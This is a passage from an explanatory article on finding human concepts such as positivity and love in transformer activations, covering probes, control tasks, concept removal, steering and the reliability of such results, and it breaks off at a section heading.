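# Finding Human Concepts in Transformer Activations, and How Clean the Results Are

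## What an activation is and what researchers look for in it

A large language model is a program that takes in a passage of text and computes a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. To write, it picks one of these, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Between taking in the passage and producing the scores, the model works only with numbers, which researchers call activations. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of the work in this field is a search for concepts that people already have names for, such as whether a film review is favourable, whether a noun is plural, or whether a character in a story loves another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the search for concepts depends on some details of that design.

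### How a sentence passes through a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "I love this film" into four, one for each word. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table, called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, each list has 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), an early attempt to read a transformer's intermediate steps. At this stage, the list for "love" is the same in a film review as in a tennis score, apart from a term that marks its position in the text.

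The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in this GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer). The MLP works on each token's list separately, while attention carries information from one token's list to another's, so the list at "film" can hold information about "love". In models that write text, a token can receive information from the tokens before it but not from those after it. The numbers at "love" are therefore the same in "I love this film" as in "I love how bad this film is", and any difference between the two can appear only at later tokens.

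Each part computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the existing one. The running total for a token is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own and at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Here, an activation mainly means the running total for one token after one layer. It may be a few hundred numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

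According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, an activation at the first layer holds little more than the identity of its own token. By the last layer it holds a prediction of the next token. The model multiplies the final list at "film" by one more table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. After "I love this film", a full stop or "because" should score high, and "wrench" low.

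### Vectors, directions and steering

A list of numbers is a vector, and a vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The vector (2, 1) points two steps to the right and one step up. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so the dot product of (2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The arithmetic is the same in 1,600 dimensions, though nobody can picture them. Suppose a model had two-number activations, and those for positive texts lay towards (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. That arrow would be a direction for positivity, and an activation's dot product with it would be a positivity score, which measures how far the activation reaches in that direction.

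| Activation | Length | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2 | 0.89 |
| (4, 2) | 4.47 | 4 | 0.89 |
| (1, −2) | 2.24 | −1 | −0.45 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The activation (4, 2) points the same way as (2, 1) but is twice as long, so its dot product is doubled. Its cosine similarity is the same, because cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The longest vector in the table, (4, −3), scores zero on both measures. An activation can carry plenty of information without carrying any along the direction being measured.

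Two random directions in a 1,600-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.025 above or below zero. A cosine as low as 0.2 can therefore be a strong match in a real model. This comparison is only approximate, because real activations do not spread evenly over the space.

Researchers usually look for directions rather than inspecting entries one at a time. Elhage and Nanda's group point out that the layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. One could therefore rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically although every entry of every activation has changed. On this argument, there is no reason to expect the 731st number to mean anything in particular. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from evidence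 that single entries do stand out, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each dimension.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer a model. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, the later layers compute with the altered activations, and the researchers observe how the output changes. In the two-number model, adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to (1, −2) gives (2.8, 0.4), and the positivity score rises from −1 to 2. Whether an addition is large or small depends on the length of the original activations, so *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports steering strengths relative to the average activation length at the layer. A strength of 0.5 means half that length.

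The best-known demonstration dates from May 2024, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported finding a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When this direction was amplified, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form, and it mentioned the bridge in reply to almost any query. Such experiments test whether a direction has a causal role. Activation along a direction may rise and fall with a concept in the input without affecting anything else in the model. If amplifying it changes the output in the matching way, the later layers must be using it, or at least be able to.

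### Neurons

Researchers also look at the MLP's hidden units, called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the dot product of the activation with its own direction and passes the result through a function that mutes low values. It then multiplies one fixed vector by its output and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 6,400 per layer in the largest GPT-2 and about 307,000 altogether. The rotation argument does not apply to neurons, because the muting function acts on each one separately. There is therefore more reason to expect a single neuron to have its own meaning than a single entry of the residual stream.

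Early results were discouraging because many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs in more features than it has room for by letting them overlap. But Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the famous cases of polysemanticity. The definition still holds, but how many neurons fit it is an open question.

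### The logit lens

One table in the model does connect numbers with words, namely the unembedding, and the logit lens consists in using it early. A researcher takes an activation from a middle layer and passes it through the model's final steps as if it had come from the last layer:

scores = unembedding matrix × normalised activation

Normalising here means rescaling the list, which the model does before the unembedding anyway. *J-Space*, a 2026 Hugging Face explainer, describes the method as finding which token would come out if all the remaining layers added nothing. Because the stream is a sum, the same method can also isolate what a single layer or attention head contributes to the scores. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this variant direct logit attribution.

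When nostalgebraist first tried the lens on GPT-2, with a passage about GPT-3 as input, the early guesses were mostly wrong but often sensible. The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the top guess often stopped changing well before the final layer. After "model with 175", the middle layers gave "million" and the final layers gave a comma, but the passage continues with "billion". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive".

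A model could use different coordinates in every layer and predict just as well, and the lens would then show gibberish. According to *interpreting GPT*, the lens works because each layer only adds to what is already there, which tends to keep the coordinates the same, and because training usually favours many small changes over one big one. This explanation holds better for some models than for others. Belrose and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the lens gave nothing readable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so they trained a small correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, a newer refinement, replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect, but its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

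The lens also works on a direction, without any input text. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the unembedding to their direction for "loving" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five tokens it raised most were "treas", "loved", "♥", "treasure" and "loving", which fit the concept. The five it lowered most were "supposedly", "presumably", "passive", "allegedly" and the fragment "fric", so the opposite direction is closer to doubt than to hatred. Such a list is a useful hint about what a direction represents, but it is limited to single tokens. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, notes that concepts without a standard word, such as credibility, do not project cleanly onto a vocabulary.

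### Why nobody can look a concept up

Training repeatedly compares the model's scores with the token that came next in an enormous amount of text, and adjusts the weights, the model's permanent numbers, so that the right token would have scored a little higher. No one specifies that a certain number, neuron or direction should stand for love, and the finished model doesn't come with a list of what its numbers represent. For "I love this film", the largest GPT-2 produces 4 tokens × 48 layers × 1,600 numbers = 307,200 numbers in the residual stream alone. Researchers also can't be sure which layers to examine. Henry tracked seven concepts, including sentiment, through 35 models and found that the activations for the two sides of a concept move apart over a stretch of layers, often over more than one such stretch.

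Researchers search activations for concepts in four main ways. They can collect labelled texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and compute a direction that separates the activations of the two groups. Without labels, they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to learn a dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation from just a few of them; people then work out what each direction responds to. They can train a language model to translate an activation into a written description, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), though the descriptions are sometimes false. They can also study single neurons, looking at what activates each one and what it adds to the residual stream.

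Few current tools analyze individual neurons, according to Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). The approach has recently gained new advocates, including Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely.

Positivity and love are a good pair of concepts for trying these methods. Positivity is broad and has a clear opposite, and labelled examples are easy to find because reviews often come with star ratings. Love is narrower and harder to define, and the word and the concept often occur separately. "I love this film" uses the word to express a liking. In one test prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues' study, someone who still wakes up grateful every morning after thirty years of marriage describes love without naming it. A result is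 clean only if what researchers find responds to the concept wherever it occurs and to nothing else, and also passes some further tests.

It is harder to judge how clean these results are than a list with a heart in it suggests. The same study measured activations just before Claude's reply to twelve such prompts, each written to evoke a different emotion. All twelve activated the "loving" direction, including one from a person facing eviction and one from a person whose home someone was breaking into. The researchers connect this with Claude's tendency to answer with empathy. If they are right, the direction reflected warmth in the reply Claude was about to give. But the direction could also respond to something other than love and produce the same scores.

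## What would count as finding a concept, and finding it cleanly

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "loving" direction was active before replies to a grateful spouse and to someone facing eviction. Whether it is a direction for love depends on what we require of such a direction. Three claims are easy to confuse. A concept is decodable if a classifier can recover it from a model's activations. The model represents the concept if something in the activations has the function of standing for it. The model uses the concept if its later layers, and eventually its output, depend on that representation.

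The evidence usually starts with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labeled activations and then test on new ones. A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation with a list of learned weights and gives a positive label if the result passes a threshold, so its weights are a direction in activation space. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which uses probes to follow concepts through a text, takes the usual view that reasonable accuracy suggests the model encodes the property. That accuracy doesn't show that the model acts on the property.

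### From decodable to used

Spelled out, the whole inference runs like this:

1. A probe predicts the concept accurately on new examples.
2. It can do so only if the activations carry information about the concept itself.
3. If they carry this information, the model has learned to represent the concept.
4. If the model represents the concept, its later layers read the representation.
5. So the model uses the concept in producing its output.

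High probe accuracy does not always mean that the activations contain information about the concept. First, the probe may have learned to compute the concept from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Second, the probe may rely on something correlated with the concept. If most of the favourable reviews in a training set are of comedies, a probe can score well by detecting comedies. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to make it as easy as possible to learn only the concept.

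Carrying information may also fall short of representing. Smoke carries information about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with a long philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of this relation. On the simplest version, a successful probe is nearly enough to show that a model represents a concept. The philosopher Fred Dretske added a condition: a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. After that period the state can misrepresent, which smoke cannot do. If a positivity direction is active on a sarcastic rave review and the model goes on to recommend the film, the model has mistaken the review for a positive one. That error would be better evidence that the direction represents positivity than another correct reading would be.

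Even if the residual stream contains a real representation of the concept, later layers might not use it, or might use it for a purpose other than the one the researchers have in mind. Accuracy on labelled examples can't rule out either possibility.

### Checks on the probe

Hewitt and Liang designed a test of how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on recurrent networks, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they made a control task. Every word in the vocabulary got a random label from the same 45, and kept it wherever it occurred, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. There is no grammar in these labels, and a probe can only learn them by memorising them word by word. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

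selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have reached its score largely by memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to ten units, accuracy hardly changed and selectivity rose to 16.6. A positivity probe could also score well by memorising a list of words such as "superb" and "dreadful".

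Selectivity is hard to interpret because control labels depend on the word's identity, which activations usually contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that a probe's accuracy on random labels may come partly from information already in the activations. High selectivity doesn't prove that a probe found the target property either, because a probe that detects a correlated property, such as whether a film is a comedy, would also do better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, nonetheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property.

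So the control has to match the shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written-out reasoning will correct the model's answer. Earlier activations succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between activation and label. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels still scored higher than this control, by 0.284 on average in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

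*Inside the Loop* (2026) instead compares its probes with probes trained on fully shuffled labels. This control is weaker because those probes can only guess on new examples, so subtracting their score removes little more than chance performance. The study also uses an untrained model as a control.

An untrained network has the same design as the trained one but random weights, so anything a probe reads from it did not come from training those weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe still labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for ELMo's first layer and 96.6% for its second. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the second layer than for the untrained network, but selectivity was much higher, at 31.4 against 20.6, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity. On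 a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the probe scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

This baseline bears on Dretske's condition because it helps to separate what a model has learned from what the input and architecture provide without training. It cannot show that the trained model uses what it has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two models and measured decodability by selectivity. It also measured how sensitive the training loss was to changes along the directions the probes had found. For several concepts, this sensitivity peaked and then declined while the probes kept improving or levelled off, so a concept can stay easy to decode while next-token prediction becomes less sensitive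 to it.

### Taking a concept out

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it from the activations and see what the model can no longer do. In the two-number model, subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a positivity score of zero. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations and compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions.

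| Property | Most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

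Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the starts of phrases quite well, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties they tried, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage done by removal. But the result for phrases holds only for the last layer and for words that BERT could see in its input. When they hid the word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, removing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

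The first row gives reason to doubt that these drops measure how much BERT uses a property. The procedure removed 738 directions to erase grammatical relations from activations only 768 numbers long, and removing random directions was almost as destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties. They then used a gentler method that removes one direction per category. Removing grammatical relations this way cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while random removal left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the drop from losing them is probably closer to 15 percentage points than 87.

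Other studies remove too little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, criticises the common practice of deleting only the direction that a probe found. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no answer twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy gives (0, y), and a new probe can recover the answer from the second. Performance collapses if the later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second, but neither outcome shows what the model would do without the information. In Jiang's small sequence models, trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones, new probes recovered full accuracy after such a deletion.

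Jiang then kept removing directions until new probes performed at or near chance, or until 100 directions had been removed. On tasks where deleting one direction had lowered the models' performance by at most 4.9%, this lowered it by between 78% and 98% in nine cases out of ten. Removing as many random directions had almost no effect. It was therefore wrong to conclude from the single-direction test that the models did not need the information. In one run, however, the model solved the task as well as before, even though no linear probe could find the information at the layer tested. The model may have kept a copy in a form that linear probes miss, which no method of this kind can rule out.

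### Putting a concept in

Steering does the opposite and adds a direction. Adding any direction may change what the model writes, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of adding a random direction of the same size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) made this comparison for a correctness direction in Qwen2-7B, on 617 questions that were not used to find the direction. The effect was 9.1 percentage points for the learned direction and −0.8 for a random one.

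Even when steering with a direction works, the model's later layers may not depend on that direction when nobody is steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language a model wrote in by adding a direction, but removing that direction did not fully erase the language from the model. The paper treats the direction as a useful part of a broader representation.

A failure is harder to interpret. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied an effect from behavioural economics in which people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated the two situations, including in prompts written by a different model. If that direction governed risk-taking, adding and subtracting it should have moved the model's bets in opposite directions. Instead, the average bet rose in both cases,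 by 7 francs in one and 12 in the other, when the maximum bet was 1,000 francs and the changes to the activations were equal in size. The median change was zero both times. The model may not use this information when it bets. But the intervention could also have been at the wrong layer, or along a direction that separates the two situations but isn't the one later layers use.

Good decoding doesn't predict good steering, either. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on four models to predict what kind of event comes next in a story. Probes worked best in Gemma, but in a small pilot, steering failed in Gemma and worked in both directions in OLMo. The scoring is also somewhat noisy, and researchers often leave it to another model. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared a model judge with the majority verdict of three people on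 320 pairs of outputs. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

A model can represent a concept without that representation affecting the next word it writes. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B raised a probe's toxicity score and which raised the score of the next token. Removing the features that raised only the toxicity score cut it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that raised only the next token's score changed the next token every time and left the toxicity score almost the same. For example, a model reading a complaint that quotes an insult can represent the insult and still continue with a neutral word. Palit and colleagues looked only one token ahead, so the representation could still matter for the reply a few sentences later.

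### Five measures of a clean result

A concept can pass all these checks and still not be found cleanly. Cleanness is a matter of degree, and five quantities cover most of what people mean by it. Here, a direction "fires" when an activation's score along it passes a chosen threshold.

| Measure | What to compute | How a direction for love could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of cases with the concept in which it fires | It misses the couple married for thirty years because nobody mentions love |
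| Precision | The share of its firings in which the concept is present | It fires on "love" in a tennis score |
| Transfer | Recall and precision on kinds of text it was not built from | It works on short stories and fails on text messages |
| Selective effect | The change in the matching behaviour when steered, beside the change in everything else | It makes the writing fonder, and also vaguer and longer |
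| Agreement | The similarity of results from other methods, samples or training runs | Two halves of the same data give two different directions |

A lower threshold raises recall, usually at the expense of precision, so neither number means much without the other. Precision also depends heavily on how common the concept is. Take a probe that catches 95% of cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a concept present in 1% of tokens. In 10,000 tokens, the concept is present in 100 and the probe catches 95 of them. It also fires on 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms. So its precision is

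95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

and about five out of six firings are wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is what most researchers build, the same probe has a precision of 95%. To reach even 90% at the lower frequency, it would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 940. A direction for positivity may look clean in film reviews, where perhaps half the texts are favourable, and a direction for love with the same error rates would be mostly noise in ordinary web text. Plain accuracy hides the problem further: in the BERT experiment, the probe for names scored 93.5%, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 86.1%.

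Good results often fail to transfer. In one case from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe fitted in one context failed in another, although a probe fitted on both could read the truth perfectly in the second. Even when a probe reads only its own concept, steering may not change only that concept. The probes in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on all others, but steering still ran into problems, which the paper attributes to the methods used to find the steering directions.

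Agreement is the easiest of the five to achieve. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, split the examples for each of 17 concepts in half and computed a direction from each half. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.76 in one model and about 0.97, close to perfect, in seven others. But a method that makes the same error every time would also produce directions that agree.

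### Labels that are wrong before any model reads them

All of these measures assume that someone knows where the concept is present. Henry's data show that this assumption can be unreliable. Each concept has about 250 pairs of similar passages, one expressing the concept and the other meant to lack it. Fourteen language models generated the passages, and the set includes only pairs whose labels several models agreed on. When 31 people checked a sample of 180 pairs, they found 119 of the pairs (66%) clean on the first pass.

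The problems were concentrated in a few concepts. For 14 of the 17, at least 76% of the human ratings were favourable. The figure was about 63% for causation and deception and 45% for moral valence, where none of the ten sampled pairs passed. The "absent" passages for moral valence should have had no moral charge, but they described morally bad things, which also express the concept. A direction built from them runs from bad to good and is a poor measure of whether a passage raises a moral matter at all. The same mistake is easy to make with love, since the opposite of a love letter could be a hateful letter or an electricity bill, and the two choices may give different directions.

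No automatic test would have caught this. Henry notes that a probe separates such opposites perfectly, and the study's main result was 69.2% with or without the three weak concepts. In an earlier version of the data, about 72% of the pairs for one concept, smuggling data out, had reversed labels. If those pairs were otherwise typical, the average difference would have been 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct one, so the direction would have been stable but backwards.

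Bad labels also make scores harder to interpret. If one label in ten is wrong at random, a probe that detects the concept perfectly will score about 90%, and a probe that scores 98% has learned some of the errors.

### Concepts with fuzzy borders

Better labelling can fix mistakes, but careful people would still disagree about some cases, such as whether "a decent way to spend a wet Sunday" is positive, or whether keeping a dead friend's voicemail is love. One could argue that a concept without sharp borders can't have a clean representation, because there is no fact for the representation to match.

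The best reply is that a concept with a fuzzy border can still depend on something we can measure precisely. Nobody can say exactly what height makes a person tall, but height is easy to measure. A direction gives a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, which suits concepts that come in degrees. A clean direction for positivity would give a middling score to a passage that splits readers, such as the wet Sunday. Researchers could test this by comparing the direction's scores with the share of readers who call each passage positive.

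This works only if the concept is a single quantity. Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Love may be like that, with romantic love, devotion to a child and love of cheese sharing some qualities in pairs but none across all three. A single direction fitted to all of them would be an average, reliable for typical cases and unreliable for the rest, however good the labels were. Concepts seem to differ in this respect. The project page *Concept definitions* scores 20 concepts by how much their direction shifts from one question to another, and those that shift more are harder to steer with a single direction. This difference could come from the concepts themselves or from how a model stores them.

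The reply seems right for concepts that are a matter of degree, and positivity is close to being one. Whether it is right for love is an open question, but experiments can address it. If a direction computed only from romantic examples also detects a parent's devotion, but not mere praise or politeness, then the uses of the word have more in common, at least in the model, than we would expect from the argument from games.

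## Positivity as a direction in activation space

Positivity is easier to test than love, and the best-known early result on it comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. Its summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, one per unit, and its training used no labels for which reviews were favourable.

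One of those units tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone separated favourable from unfavourable IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The other units therefore add little to what this one provides, but they could still hold copies of the same information. Radford and colleagues went further and concluded that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in a single number.

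Fixing the unit's value at 1 also made the network generate praise, and fixing it at −1 made it generate complaints, though some of these contained a favourable sentence. The results were weaker on Yelp reviews of local businesses, where accuracy improved little after about ten labelled examples. With all 598,000 examples it reached 95.22%, slightly less than the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Radford's group suggests this was because the network was trained on product reviews and had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere.

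A single unit is a special case of a direction, a vector with a 1 in one entry and zeros elsewhere. Researchers have little reason to expect positivity to correspond to a single entry in a transformer's residual stream, so they compute a direction from labelled texts.

### Two ways to compute the direction

The simplest method is difference of means. Researchers run favourable and unfavourable texts through the model, record one activation per text at a chosen layer, and average each group separately. The direction is

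d = mean of the positive activations − mean of the negative activations

Suppose each of a model's activations has three numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1, 0) for positive texts and (−1, 1, 2) for negative ones. The difference is (4, 0, −2). Dividing it by its length, √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.472, gives the unit direction (0.894, 0, −0.447). The second number is 0 because its average was the same in both groups.

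To classify a text, we take the dot product of its activation with this direction. The positive average scores 2.683 and the negative average scores −1.789. The usual threshold is halfway between them, at 0.447, and a text that scores above it counts as positive.

A neutral text, such as the terms of a lease, might have the activation (1, 1, −3). Its first number is exactly halfway between the two averages, as it should be for a neutral text. But its score is 1 × 0.894 + (−3) × (−0.447) = 2.236, so the method classifies it as positive, and nearly as positive as the average rave review. The third number causes this error. Suppose it tracks formality, with lower values for more formal writing. The complaints in the training set happened to be more casual than the praise, so formality became part of the direction, which raises the scores of very formal texts like this lease.

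If the researchers had matched the two groups for formality, the averages might have been (3, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1). The direction would then be (1, 0, 0) with a threshold of 1, and the lease would score exactly 1, on the border. Difference of means removes only what is balanced between the groups.

The main alternative is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and a constant b:

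probability of positive = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here a is the activation and w is the list of weights. Training starts with all weights at zero, so every text gets a probability of 0.5. For each text, the method subtracts the predicted probability from the correct answer (1 for positive, 0 for negative), multiplies the activation by this error, and adds a small fraction of the result to the weights. A positive text at (3, 1, 0) has an error of 0.5 and contributes (1.5, 0.5, 0). A negative text at (−1, 1, 2) has an error of −0.5 and contributes (0.5, −0.5, −1). The sum is (2, 0, −1), which points in the same direction as the difference of means.

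When the groups are the same size, the first step of logistic regression points along the difference between their means. The two methods diverge later, as errors on easy texts shrink and hard texts have more influence on the updates. Logistic regression can also give less weight to an activation value that varies widely within both groups. But it cannot correct for formality if the training set contains few formal complaints or casual raves, because formality then helps predict the labels.

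### One direction in transformers

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), the standard study of sentiment in transformers, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues filled a template with positive or negative words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and used five methods to compute a direction from the activations at the adjectives. Two of the methods are described above. Another, principal component analysis, ignores the labels and takes the direction along which the activations vary most. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters and subtracts one centre from the other. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction to have as much effect as possible on the model's answer.

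To test the directions, they then took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment, copied the score along each direction from one text to the other, and counted how often the model's prediction flipped.

| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Verdicts flipped, template reviews | Verdicts flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.991 | 86.4% | 16.8% |
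| Principal component analysis | 0.946 | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.831 | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| DAS | 0.869 | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.005 | 0% | 0.6% |

The cosines come from the first layer of GPT-2 small and the swaps from the larger Pythia-1.4b. The two methods that agreed least, k-means and DAS, still had a cosine of 0.726, far above chance. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five directions are noisy approximations of the same one. But similar directions can differ greatly in effect. On real reviews, DAS flipped three times as many verdicts as any other method (last column). Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit and may push activations into states the model never reaches on its own, so its lead could be partly an artefact.

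Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer reduced Pythia-2.8b's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 100% to 62%. Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only reviews the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Much of the sentiment was stored at punctuation, which Tigges's group calls summarisation. Removing the direction only at commas reduced performance by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect, although a comma is neither positive nor negative. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average for commas reduced it by 19 points, so most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along the sentiment direction. Storing sentiment there makes sense in a model where tokens can only receive information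 from earlier ones, because the end of a clause is the first point where the whole clause is available.

The same study tested this with short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Changing only the phrases reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and changing only the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered only 0.29 times as much as the phrase before it. Inserting 22 irrelevant tokens raised this ratio to 1.15.

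Later removal experiments found smaller effects. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions at one layer of two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points on tweets, but by only 1.5 and 4.2 on film reviews. Part of this loss was due to the size of the change. When they scaled the removal down to match the disturbance from removing random directions, the extra loss on tweets was 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger, and no effect on film reviews remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiments are not directly comparable, since Tigges's group intervened at every layer with a direction trained for maximum effect. But 76% is probably near the upper end of the effect of removing such a direction.

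A probe may also recover sentiment after the axis is removed. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-4B scored a random positive review above a random negative one 90.9% of the time. After the researchers removed their positive-negative axis and trained a new probe, the figure was 90.7%. Such an axis can carry sentiment information and still be far from the only place where the model stores it.

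### Where in the model sentiment appears

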